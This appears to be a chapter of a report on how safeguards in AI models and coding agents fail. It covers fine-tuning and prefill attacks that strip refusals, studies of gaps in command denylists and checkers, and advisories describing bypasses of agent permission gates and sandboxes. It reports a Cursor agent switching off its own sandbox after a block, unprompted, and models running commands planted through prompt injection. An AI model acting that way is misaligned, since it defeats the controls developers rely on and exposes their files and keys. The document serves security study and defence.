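An API can also let developers change the model itself, or part of its answer, in ways an app doesn't. With *fine-tuning*, a developer trains the model further on their own examples, usually to teach it a style or a specialised task. This can easily remove learned refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the resulting model complied with most harmful requests.

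Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less severely. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. The developers probably wouldn't notice, because the model would handle customer service well and nobody would be testing its refusals.

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen training data with its moderation service and GPT-4. Qi and colleagues showed the limits of screening by achieving almost the same effect with a small set of examples that contained nothing openly harmful and only taught the model to be absolutely obedient. A filter that inspects training examples one at a time can't easily detect their combined effect on the model, and it would find nothing to flag in the benign data that weakened refusals.

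The other important option is *prefilling*, in which the developer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Developers have used it for harmless purposes, such as making a model start with the data they want instead of an introduction. But it can also skip the point at which a model would normally refuse, because a language model generates each piece of text based on what comes before, and an answer that begins by agreeing is more likely to continue that way.

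In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues explained why this worked so well on the models they tested. Refusal training had mostly changed the first few words of an answer. If the model began with a refusal, it stayed safe, but if those first words were not a refusal, it behaved much more like a model without safety training. This also helps explain the effect of the wording rules in Wei and colleagues' experiments, which made it awkward for a model to begin with a refusal.

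Anthropic had long let API users prefill, or write the start of the model's answer, but withdrew this option for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The API now returns an error if a request to that model includes a prefill, and Anthropic offers other ways to obtain a fixed output format. Because the API rejects these requests, the safeguard doesn't depend on the model's ability to recover from a bad opening.

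Makers have also withdrawn options with no obvious connection to safety. Fedorinina and colleagues could set the randomness of GPT-5.4's answers to zero but not that of GPT-5.5, and Klem and Peters couldn't control it for ChatGPT-5.3. Removing options makes the API more like the app, but it also leaves researchers fewer ways to find out why the two differ. These changes don't affect open models that people download and run themselves. Anyone with a suitable computer can still fine-tune such a model or write the start of its answer, and the maker can't stop them.

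## Tests of command rules in coding agents

A maker can close a route by removing an option from its API, but a coding agent can hardly work without the command line. Developers therefore keep it open and write rules about which commands the agent may run. Two large-scale studies from 2026 tested these rules. One examined the lists developers write, and the other the software that applies them.

### How a gate handles a command

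The agent proposes a line of text. The checker, which is part of the permission gate, parses it into commands and their arguments. The gate then compares the commands with the denylist and the allowlist, and refers anything on neither list to the user or to a guard classifier. If the gate approves the line, the agent's software passes the original text to a shell, the program that runs command lines. The shell parses the text again by its own rules, fills in any variables and starts the programs named in it. Each program interprets its own arguments.

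The checker, the shell and the program each interpret the same line, but the gate's decision depends only on the checker's interpretation. OpenAI's *Rules* explains how Codex, the company's coding agent, tries to limit differences between these interpretations. If a line contains only plain words joined by simple connectors, Codex splits it and checks each command separately. A rule that allows the agent to add files to version control therefore doesn't approve a line that adds the files and then erases the disk. If the line contains variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex doesn't try to interpret it and checks the whole line as a single command. In July 2026, *Permissions*, the manual of the open-source agent OpenCode, described a simpler method in which the software compares each rule with the complete text of the line.

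Agents also differ in how they resolve conflicting rules. Suppose a developer forbids an agent to publish code, then later adds a broad rule that allows every version-control command. Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule and Claude Code checks deny rules first, so both still block publishing. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so it allows publishing. The same list of rules can therefore have different effects when a developer copies it from one agent to another.

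### 1,709 denylists from GitHub

In June 2026, Chen and Lin tested 1,709 denylists written for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The lists came from public GitHub projects and contained 13,332 rules in total. Claude Code lists were by far the most common, appearing in 24,453 projects, and the researchers took a random sample of 1,000.

To find the commands a list had missed, the researchers had to know what each command on a computer can do. They gave a language model the documentation for the commands on a standard installation of Debian, a version of Linux. The model proposed ways each command might perform one of seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting or copying a file, or changing its permissions or owner.

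Software then ran every proposal in a sandbox and checked its effect, so the results don't depend on the model's knowledge being correct. To test whether a command could read a file, for example, the software put a random string in a new file and looked for that string in the command's output. When a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times. The experiment took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which an attacker could easily afford.

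For each operation, such as copying files, the researchers took only the lists with at least one rule against it and calculated the share that were incomplete, meaning they missed at least one command able to perform the operation. The share ranged from 69.0% for the operation that developers blocked best to 98.6% for the one they blocked worst.

A single missed command makes a list incomplete, so these percentages don't show how much the lists missed. The researchers also counted how many entries an incomplete list would need to fully block each operation.

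| Operation | Fewest entries to add | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |

A developer who wants to keep an agent from reading a password file has to add the most entries, 217 on average. Blocking every operation that a list already targets takes 180 entries on average and up to 603. This average is lower because many lists don't target reading. The counts may include several forms of the same command. Chen and Lin also sort commands by how many of the operations they can perform, but that analysis covers only 144 commands, and they don't explain why this number is lower than the entry counts.

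The counts are probably also too low because the model can only have found some of the possible alternatives, and a developer's computer usually has more programs than a fresh installation of Debian. The study left out network operations, such as sending a file to a stranger, because testing them would have required simulated servers.

Lists from popular projects, those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, were incomplete least often for four of the seven operations. But only 11 of the 1,709 lists came from such projects, and 1,629 came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, so the study provides little evidence about how large software teams write their rules.

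The makers of coding agents also miss commands. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of interpreters and shells that its classifier must always review, even if a user's allow rules would approve them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted an interpreter installed on every common version of Linux and reported this to Anthropic.

If a denylist misses a command and no allow rule covers it, the gate still refers the command to the user or the classifier. Chen and Lin argue that this adds little protection, because users accept 93% of prompts. But that figure covers all prompts, most of which presumably concern harmless commands, so it doesn't show how often users would approve a command that prints their passwords. However, a user who approves almost everything is unlikely to read each request closely.

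### Why developers miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three possible explanations. The simplest is that developers leave out commands they have never heard of. Commands with a lower Debian popularity ranking were more likely to be missing from the lists. This pattern was strong for reading, writing and creating files but almost absent for deleting them.

The researchers also considered whether developers leave some commands off deliberately because those commands have harmless uses. The median command that could perform more than one of the seven operations was a gap in 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. The researchers count this explanation as confirmed, but the evidence for it is weaker. A command that can perform several operations will be a gap in more lists even if nobody left it off on purpose, because it can get around rules against any of them.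 The study didn't ask developers which omissions were deliberate.

The researchers rejected the idea that developers overlook commands whose abilities are obscure. Commands were confirmed gaps in 40.1% of cases where their short help page mentioned the operation, compared with 5.7% where it didn't. This comparison doesn't settle the question, since most commands whose help page doesn't mention an operation presumably can't perform it.

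The two explanations call for different repairs. An automatic search like this one could complete developers' lists if they don't know the commands, but if they left useful commands off deliberately, a complete list would stop the agent from doing work they want done.

Few researchers have studied mistakes in the rules themselves. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of the proposed ways of enforcing a policy deals with errors made by the person who writes the policy. None of the papers on sandboxes or access control had tested its own defence against the kinds of gap that Chen and Lin found.

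### Comparing a checker's verdict with a command's effect

Chen and Lin assumed that the gate applies every rule correctly. In November 2026, *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested that assumption with differential testing, which means giving the same input to two programs and looking for disagreements. Li gave each command to the maker's own checker and recorded the verdict, then ran the same text in a real shell inside an isolated container and recorded which programs started and which files changed. A checker fails a case if it approves a command whose actual effect breaks the policy. Li left out commands that turned out to have no forbidden effect, so that broken attacks wouldn't count in a checker's favor.

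The study covered eight agents: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI. It did not cover Claude Code or Cursor, and Li excluded closed products whose terms forbid automated testing. The main policy was read-only. It allowed a short list of programs for inspecting files and forbade all other programs and any lasting change to a file. The table shows the lowest and highest share of forbidden cases that any of the eight checkers approved.

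| Kind of test case | Cases | Lowest share approved | Highest share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from published security advisories | 33 | 6.1% | 63.6% |
| Combinations of shell syntax | 405 | 1.5% | 55.8% |
| Attack templates | 968 | 0.9% | 45.9% |
| Automatically altered commands | 2,685 | 3.6% | 48.7% |
| Allowed programs misused through their own arguments | 55 | 16.4% | 85.5% |
| Changes to files in the project | 28 | 14.3% | 96.4% |

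Five of the checkers approved at most 4% of the syntax cases, so good parsing helps. But three of those five approved more than 70% of the cases in which an allowed program's arguments made it do something forbidden.

Li also replaced the read-only policy with a broad allowlist and a denylist of dangerous programs. Six of the checkers then approved more of the attack templates, with the rate for one rising from 43% to 87%, while the results of the other two didn't change. Part of this increase is expected, because the broader policy permits some commands that the read-only policy forbids.

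Stricter checkers interrupt the user more. Of 161 harmless read-only commands, five checkers asked the user to approve fewer than 4%, while the other three asked about between 11% and 23%. But even the checker that interrupted most often approved 71% of the cases involving misused arguments.

### Where the verdict and the effect part ways

Li traced the failures to 17 causes. Two are permissive defaults, and the other 15 are defects in how the software enforces its rules. Most of the defects arise when the checker parses the line, when a program interprets its own arguments, or when the agent's software decides whether to use the sandbox.

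Seven defects are parsing errors. In one, a parsing library that two of the agents share mistook a second command for part of the first command's arguments. The shell ran both commands, but the agents didn't check the second against their deny rules. Because the fault was in the library, neither maker could have found it by reviewing its own rules.

A checker can also parse a line correctly and still approve something forbidden. Some programs for inspecting files can also write their results to a file or start another program when given certain options. The checker correctly identifies which program will run, but approves it by name without checking what the option does. All eight checkers approved some cases of this kind. One maker had written special checks for 15 programs, but its checker still approved 20 of the 55 cases. Those special checks are denylists of options, and they have the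 same weakness as denylists of commands.

Some failures did not involve parsing or arguments. In one agent, the checker correctly detected a command nested inside another and returned a verdict to ask the user, but a later step found an allow rule for the outer command and changed the verdict to approval. Another agent, while starting up, ran a program named in the project's version-control settings. The program ran outside the sandbox, before the model had done anything. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that checks also apply during start-up covers this case.

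Li reported the defects to the makers on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the exact inputs for 90 days to give them time to make repairs. Outside researchers can't fully repeat the tests until then, and the makers have had little time to dispute the findings. *ParseGap* is a recent preprint by a single author, who also proposes a replacement gate and so has an interest in showing that existing ones fail. But the method leaves little room for judgement, since it checks whether a file changed.

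Li chose most of the test cases to defeat checkers, so the approval rates don't measure harm in ordinary use, and a different selection would have produced different percentages. In a test closer to normal work, Li replayed 60 recorded agent sessions of real programming tasks, with 1,457 shell commands, and tested six of the makers' checkers against the read-only policy. For three checkers, about 1% of the commands they approved broke the policy, not counting routine updates to version-control records. The rate was zero for another and 12% for a fifth. It was 52% for the sixth, which Li could not set to the same policy. Most of these violations were an agent editing files as part of its task, so these rates don't measure harm either.

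*ParseGap* also doesn't count reading secret files as a violation. It tests whether a read-only policy prevents changes, so its results don't show whether the passwords in the developer's file are safe from the agent. Chen and Lin's results for reading are the relevant ones for that question.

### An allow rule that also switches off the sandbox

People usually add an allow rule to avoid being asked to approve the same command again. In Codex, an allow rule also lets that command run outside the sandbox.

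Li started Codex in its read-only sandbox mode, added allow rules for common inspection programs, and forbade a program that creates files. Codex compares an allow rule with the first words of a command and ignores the arguments that follow. When every command in a line matched an allow rule, Codex ran the line without a sandbox, even though the session was set to read-only. An allowed program with an option for writing files could therefore write them. In one test, an allowed program started the forbidden program.

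Li ran the 55 cases of misused arguments and the 28 changes to project files inside Codex's read-only sandbox, without the allow rules, and the sandbox prevented all of them from making lasting changes to any file. With the allow rules, the checker approved 39 of the 55 cases and 15 of the 28, so Codex would run them outside the sandbox. Li inferred this from the checker's verdicts and didn't run every case through the full product. But in ten live runs, five with each of two models, monitoring confirmed that the sandbox never started and that the forbidden effect occurred.

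Li classes this interaction as a defect, although OpenAI had documented it by June 2026. OpenAI's page on rules calls them experimental and defines "allow" as running a command outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends using such rules for specific exceptions rather than loosening the sandbox for everything. But it also describes sandboxing and approvals as "different controls that work together", so a reader could easily conclude that approving a command leaves the sandbox on.

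Some users will have allow rules without having read either page. When a user adds a command to the allow list from Codex's terminal interface, Codex saves a rule for future sessions. It can also suggest a rule when it asks for approval. OpenAI advises users to check the suggested wording carefully, since the rule will cover every command that begins with those words. OpenCode's saved approvals for shell commands are narrower, and each covers only the exact text of the command.

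Codex's behaviour suits a user who wants a trusted command to run without limits, but it is a coverage gap for one who chose read-only mode and then allowed a few programs for viewing files. Claude Code does the opposite, using the sandbox in place of the prompt. This seems safer because the running program is still restricted.

A working sandbox does not protect files that the agent is allowed to change. In another Codex mode, the agent can write within the project. The sandbox in that mode protected the version-control records and blocked changes outside the project but, as designed, allowed all 20 of Li's changes to ordinary project files. Codex's built-in check for dangerous commands could have prompted the user about the destructive changes, but it classed 27 of the 28 project-file cases as safe, including commands that delete whole folders.

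### Trials with a model at the controls

A checker's mistakes matter only if a model proposes the commands that expose them, so Li ran all eight agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and asked the models directly to run the test commands. At least one forbidden effect occurred in all 16 pairs of agent and model. In 14 of them, Li had configured rules that should have prevented it. The other two pairs both used Continue, whose default settings permitted the commands.

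Under configured rules, GPT-5.6 Luna produced the forbidden effect in 32 of 33 trials and DeepSeek in 24 of 33. A gate recognised and blocked the original command in only two of the ten failures, both in the same agent and with the same command. In six others DeepSeek didn't call the shell, and in the remaining two it wrapped the command in extra text that caused the agent to ask for approval. All 56 control trials, which used plainly permitted or plainly forbidden commands, ended as they should, so the gates were switched on throughout.

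Because Li told the models what to run, these trials show which commands the gates let through, not how often a model would try them unprompted. In a smaller set of trials on two of the agents, Li used prompt injection, planting the instructions in a project's introductory file. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the planted command in all nine trials and DeepSeek in three of nine. With so few trials, this large difference is only a rough indication, but it suggests that when a gate has a gap, the result depends heavily on whether the model itself refuses.

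### When nobody is there to approve

Developers often run agents unattended, for example to review code overnight. If a command then matches an "ask" rule, nobody is there to answer, so the software must either refuse or approve the command. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, it would refuse. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI treats "ask" as "deny" in unattended sessions. Claude Code's unattended mode does much the same.

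For two other agents, Li's test results differ from the manual. According to OpenCode, an unattended session rejects requests for permission unless the user has turned on automatic approval, but Li found that it approved them automatically. Continue's *Tool Permissions* states that shell commands need approval by default, and that unattended sessions hide any tool that needs approval. Li found that shell commands were allowed by default. The copies of the manuals date from July and May 2026 and Li's tests from November, so the products may have changed in between. The manuals may also have been wrong.

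In three of the configurations Li tested, the mode itself allowed the test commands by default: Continue's unattended mode, Cline's ordinary working mode, which has no allowlist, and the Codex mode that allows writing within the project. Li also counts it as a defect that the built-in check in the Codex mode failed to flag dangerous commands. GPT-5.6 Luna produced the intended effect in all 13 trials. DeepSeek did so in 10 of 13 and never called the shell in the other three. Continue still blocked a command for gaining administrator rights that Li had put on its denylist.

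According to Miggo's *GHSA wpqr 6v78 jr5g*, earlier versions of Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder in unattended sessions and loaded its configuration, even when the project contained changes submitted by outsiders. An update has since changed this.

A mode can also override the user's rules. In Continue, the automatic mode allows every tool and ignores the user's exclusions. The read-only mode ignores them too. It removes the tools for writing files, but Continue documents that it leaves the command line available, which can also write files. Continue's maintainers had archived the project by the time Li reported the defects, so users can't count on an update that changes this. In Claude Code, by contrast, Anthropic states that deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips all prompts.

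## Security advisories on unchecked routes in AI tools

Li found defects by running thousands of test commands. More often, someone discovers a flaw by getting past one of a product's checks and tells the maker. The maker or a public database may then publish a *security advisory*, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected and repaired versions. Most advisories have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

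After removing duplicates, Li counted 171 advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Ten well-known agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, account for 58 of them. The other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

### What the count reflects

OpenClaw has two-thirds of the advisories but may not carry two-thirds of the risk. The number of advisories depends on how many people examine a product, how easily they can do so, and whether its maintainers publish a notice for every flaw. Open-source agents are easier to examine because anyone can read their code. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many people use each product and how often.

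A product with few advisories may have had less scrutiny. Cline, Continue, OpenCode and Qwen Code are not among the ten agents in Li's count, but in Li's tests the checkers in all four products approved forbidden commands. Access to source code also affects which flaws are found. One of the Claude Code flaws described below came to light because the product's source code had leaked, which let outsiders read how it applied its rules.

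The count covers only the approval of shell commands, so it excludes flaws in file readers, preview panes and password handling. It also excludes reports that vendors declined and fixes they never announced. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* mentions a researcher who accused Anthropic of fixing two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox without properly telling users.

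### A link that led past a deny rule

A researcher at Terra Security, a company that sells security testing, noticed that several AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were built around Claude Code and ran on the user's computer. He wondered what would happen if someone used one of them on a hostile project. According to the company's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface*, he denied Claude Code access to a sensitive file, then put a symbolic link to that file in the project. Claude Code read the file through the link.

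The check compared the deny rule with the link's name, but the operating system followed the link to the protected file. An attacker could publish a project containing such a link, with a comment suggesting that the linked file had a known weakness. An agent asked to review the project's security would then have a good reason to open the file.

Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-25724, in version 2.1.7, and users with automatic updates received the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as high (7.5), while Tenable's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) rates it as low. GitLab's score is based on an attacker exploiting the flaw over a network without any action by the user. This only loosely matches Terra's scenario, in which the developer has to download the project and set the agent to work on it. A severity rating is therefore a poor way to compare flaws unless the reader knows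 what attack it is based on.

Tego AI (2026), another security company, notes that Anthropic had already fixed a similar mismatch between a link and its target before this repair, under CVE-2025-59829. Tego AI considers both repairs correct, but says they changed only the part of Claude Code that handles permissions. In July 2026, Tego AI reported the same type of flaw on another route that neither repair covered. Anthropic did not accept the reported flaw as a vulnerability.

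### Actions that never reached the check

Cursor can run commands automatically if they are on the user's allowlist. Pillar Security found that Cursor didn't check some *shell built-ins*, commands that are part of the shell itself, against that list. These built-ins could change environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. If the user then approved an ordinary command, the altered settings could make that command launch a program of the attacker's choice.

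The approval prompt described the command accurately, and running it a minute earlier would have been harmless. The attack worked even with an empty allowlist, the strictest setting available. According to @IT's Japanese report on the case, *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3 and now asks for approval when its parser can't classify a command. Cursor's documentation describes the allowlist as a best-effort measure that may not stop every bypass.

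Pillar concluded that the industry should abandon allowlists and give agents full use of the command line only in isolated environments. This case alone doesn't justify that, because an allowlist that actually blocked everything unlisted would have stopped the built-ins. Li's results on misused arguments support Pillar's conclusion better.

Isolated environments have had similar gaps. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, lets users restrict the internet addresses an agent can contact. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker applied the restriction to web traffic but not to *DNS lookups*, the requests a computer sends to find the numerical address behind a site's name. A program can hide data in the names it looks up, so it may be able to send information out without opening a forbidden site. VulDB's *Docker Sandboxes up to 0.32.x DNS Resolution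 communication channel to intended endpoints* lists versions up to 0.32.x as affected, and OSV rates the flaw 5.7, or medium.

The same problem can arise when an agent works through a graphical interface. Claude Code lets Claude click and type in Mac applications that the user has approved for the session. CodeAnt AI's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS* describes a test in which Claude controlled the Mac's file manager and command line, although the user had approved neither. All eleven attempted actions succeeded, and the last stage ran commands on the computer. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.7 and fixed it in version 2.1.243. CodeAnt AI confirmed the fix by repeating the test.

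Claude Desktop users can normally read a prompt before they send it, but *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) showed that a specially made link could bypass this check. As soon as someone clicked the link, it passed a prompt to the app and started the agent on it. Depending on the user's configuration, the attacker could then copy private conversations or run code. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

### Checks that changed above a size limit

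When a command contains several subcommands, Claude Code checks each one against the deny rules. Anthropic's engineers found that very long commands froze the interface, so they capped this check at 50 subcommands. For longer commands, Claude Code asked the user for approval instead. A comment in the code described this as a safe default because legitimate commands are rarely that long. But a model can easily write a long command, and build instructions planted in a project can lead it to do so.

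Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* describes how the company found the limit in the leaked source code and tested it. The researchers set a deny rule for a program that contacts websites. Claude Code refused to run the program by itself, but asked for approval when 50 commands that did nothing came before it. The prompt gave the reason that there were too many parts to check individually, with no warning that one of them broke a deny rule.

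Adversa AI reported on 4 April 2026 that Anthropic had apparently fixed the problem in version 2.1.90. A newer parser in the same code already checked deny rules before it stopped analyzing a long command, but the public version of Claude Code didn't use it. Adversa AI suggested either refusing commands over the limit or checking every part against the deny rules and applying the limit only to the slower analysis. The second option would keep most of the speed, because comparing short pieces of text takes little time.

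Some of Adversa AI's claims go further than its evidence. It wrote that Claude Code ignored deny rules "silently", although the prompt in its own test included a notice that the check was incomplete. It also blamed the flaw on the cost of running the model, but the internal note it cited was about a frozen interface, and it said the missing comparison would add little cost. The flaw was still serious because users were asked to approve actions that the rules should have blocked, and they might do so out of habit.

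Claude Code's desktop app had a size limit with a similar effect. Its preview pane shows HTML (web page) files that the agent has read or edited. Noma Labs found that the app opened files smaller than 256 kilobytes under a policy that prevented scripts from running. It saved larger files to disk and opened them from there, without that policy and without a working filter against reading other local files. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek*, an Italian report on the flaw, stresses that size mattered only because larger files took a route with weaker protection.

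An attacker could hide a script in a large test report and include it in an ordinary-looking project. If a developer asked Claude to review the report, the preview pane would run the script without another permission prompt. The script could then read the developer's login keys and send them to the attacker. The attack didn't require the model to follow any malicious instruction, because the app displayed the file automatically.

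Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7. Its first fix blocked direct reading of local files, but Noma Labs got around it by running the script in a separate background component that the fix didn't cover. Anthropic then released a fuller fix. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar failure in Claude's browser extension, where researchers bypassed a partial fix within a day. Anthropic has since closed that flaw too. A fix that blocks only the steps in the original report can easily leave a similar route open.

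### An approval that applied to a new destination

Docker Sandboxes keeps a developer's API keys, the secret codes that give access to online services, outside the virtual machine. When the agent contacts a service, a proxy on the developer's computer adds the key to the request, so the agent can use the key without seeing it. Developers can also install kits, which are third-party packages that set up an agent, and approve particular keys for use with them.

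Docker recorded the permitted destinations when a developer approved a kit. On later runs, it checked whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic's, but not whether the request was going to an approved address, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. An attacker who gained control of a kit could change the address in an update, and the proxy would then send the real key to the attacker.

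The virtual machine worked as intended, and the agent never had to escape it. The proxy was a confused deputy, like the compiler Hardy described, and it relied on a saved approval, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against.

PCQuest credits the discovery to Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs, who demonstrated the flaw with a test key. The flaw affected 13 services that shared the same code, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, version 0.55.0 fixed it. Docker released that version on 30 November 2026. The new version compares each destination with the ones the developer approved and treats an approval with no recorded destination as missing. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but some developers may have to approve their kits again.

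### Whether trusting a project settles the matter

Makers of AI tools and researchers disagree about how much responsibility developers accept for later harm when they agree to trust a project's folder. This affects which reports become advisories.

Forever Security, a research company, tested the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. An ordinary browser prevents a web page from running commands on the computer, a local page from reading the user's other files, and any page from choosing what appears in the address bar. The makers had loosened their built-in browsers so that an agent could preview a project or read an open page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Forever got past one of these protections in every product.

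In Cursor, a web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, which the user could approve with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and its success depended on the model. In Copilot, a page could display a false address above a fake login form. Cursor and GitHub have fixed these flaws.

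In the other three products, a local page in a hostile project could read files elsewhere on the computer. Two of them had no fix on 29 October 2026. Anthropic and Microsoft had declined Forever's reports because the developer had agreed to trust the project. OpenAI had not replied to a report from 27 July.

Tego AI's account of its declined report gives Anthropic's reasoning in more detail. Anthropic treats the trust prompt as the security boundary, and accepting it gives the project broad permission to read and edit files and run code. A malicious project with those permissions can do harm in many ways, so blocking one may not protect the developer much. Makers also have to limit what they count as a flaw in the editor. If they counted every harmful action by a trusted project, they would have to include an ordinary build script that deleted files.

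Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, argues that the prompt gives users no real protection. He says agents are almost unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Tomer Niv of Tego AI also objects that developers have to decide before they have seen what the project does. Tego AI accepts that Anthropic applied its policy consistently, but thinks the policy relies too heavily on a single click.

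Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* examined project settings that Claude Code loads automatically. Some took effect before the user had answered the trust prompt, and could start hidden commands or send the user's API key to another server. Anthropic accepted these findings as vulnerabilities. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it starts external tools or contacts the API, according to ETN's Finnish report *Check Point löysi kriittisiä haavoittuvuuksia Anthropicin koodaustyökalusta*.

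The link flaw that Terra Security found suggests another limit on the trust argument. Anthropic fixed it because Claude Code failed to enforce an explicit deny rule, and trusting a project does not withdraw that rule. Cases are harder when a project reaches a file outside its own folder and the developer has written no rule about that file. Someone who trusts a project to run its tests has not obviously agreed to let it read their login keys, even if the product's terms permit this.

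The preview pane is harder to classify because Anthropic declined a report about it from Forever on 23 July but accepted one from Noma on 24 July. Noma had first reported its flaw three weeks earlier, and the first repair also came on 24 July, so the accepted report probably concerned a way around that repair. Anthropic may have seen Noma's report as evidence that a promised protection didn't work, and Forever's as a complaint about trusted projects. The published accounts don't settle this, but a developer could reasonably find the two decisions hard to reconcile.

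Claude Code normally asks for approval before loading external tools listed in a project, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, points out that it loads them without asking in unattended runs. A company that automatically runs an agent on code from strangers therefore has to decide in advance which projects it will accept.

### How long repairs take

Some reports give the dates when researchers told the maker about a flaw and when the maker fixed it. The longest delay in the table, based on dates in the newsletter tl;dr sec, concerns Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Researchers at Varonis kept asking Copilot how to make it run a prompt without any action by the user. Copilot refused, but its explanations revealed details of its design and eventually an undocumented option that worked.

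| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: hidden command in the built-in browser | 10 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Claude Code Desktop: preview pane | 4 July 2026 | 24 July (partly) and 17 August 2026 | About 6 weeks in all |
| Cursor: shell built-ins outside the allowlist | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| Microsoft Copilot: undocumented option | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

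These four cases are too few to compare companies, and they include only flaws that makers agreed to repair. A report that a maker declines or never answers has no repair date, so an average of the published times would make makers look more responsive than they are across all reports. The times also start when someone reported the flaw, so users may have been exposed for much longer.

Makers often publish a security advisory well after they fix the flaw. Cornelißen describes five advisories on coding agents and a developer toolkit that appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026. Mistral had fixed its agent, Vibe, on 12 September, and Anthropic had fixed its toolkit for building agents in Python on 17 July, three months before the advisory. The delay gives users time to update before attackers read about the flaw. But people who update only when they hear of a security problem stay exposed until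 the advisory appears, and an attacker may find the flaw anyway by comparing the old and new versions.

One of the five products no longer has maintainers, so its flaw will remain. People can still install and run it, but updating won't remove the flaw, so they have to switch to another agent.

### Whether attackers used the flaws

Most of these reports describe attacks that researchers carried out on their own computers. They show that an attack was possible on a particular version, and often explain why, but rarely give a success rate. Forever's researchers, for example, said that their attack on Cursor sometimes failed, without saying how often. The reports also don't show how many developers had the settings, files and habits that an attacker would need.

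There is even less evidence of real attacks. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation of the link flaw as "none" in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), but that assessment dates from the day the flaw became public and can't rule out later attacks. PCQuest found no confirmation that the Docker flaw had been widely exploited.

In Docker's case, the lack of reported attacks is especially weak evidence that none occurred. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that the security log didn't show when the proxy had added a key to a request, so an administrator would have seen only an ordinary permitted connection. A developer would be more likely to discover a leaked key through an unexpected bill or unfamiliar activity on the account.

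## The limits on Grok's image editing in January 2026

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. They didn't need the technical skill that most attacks in security advisories require. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a short request, and the Grok account would post the altered picture publicly.

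The researcher Genevieve Oh counted the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, while the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to the Hungarian news report *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (444.hu, 2026).

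Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes Grok and owned X at the time. It offered the same image tools through at least five routes. On X, users could ask the Grok account in a public reply, click an edit button on the website, press and hold an image in the mobile app, or talk to the chatbot in the Grok tab. The fifth route was the separate Grok app and website, which include the image generator Grok Imagine and don't require X.

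### Three limits in two announcements

On 9 January (still 8 January in the United States), the Grok account began answering requests with a notice that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". The notice mentioned no exceptions, and Nolan reported that most users could no longer use the feature. By midday, TechSpot had updated its article to report that X had restricted only public replies, and that users without a subscription could still edit images with the button on X's website or a long press in its app. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app also still made images for free.

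X's safety team announced further measures on 14 January. News coverage often merged them into a single ban, but the statement contained three limits, each with its own scope:

- **Who may use the feature.** Only paying subscribers could create images, or edit them through the Grok account, on X.
- **What it may produce.** The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. As *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains, this limit applied in every country.
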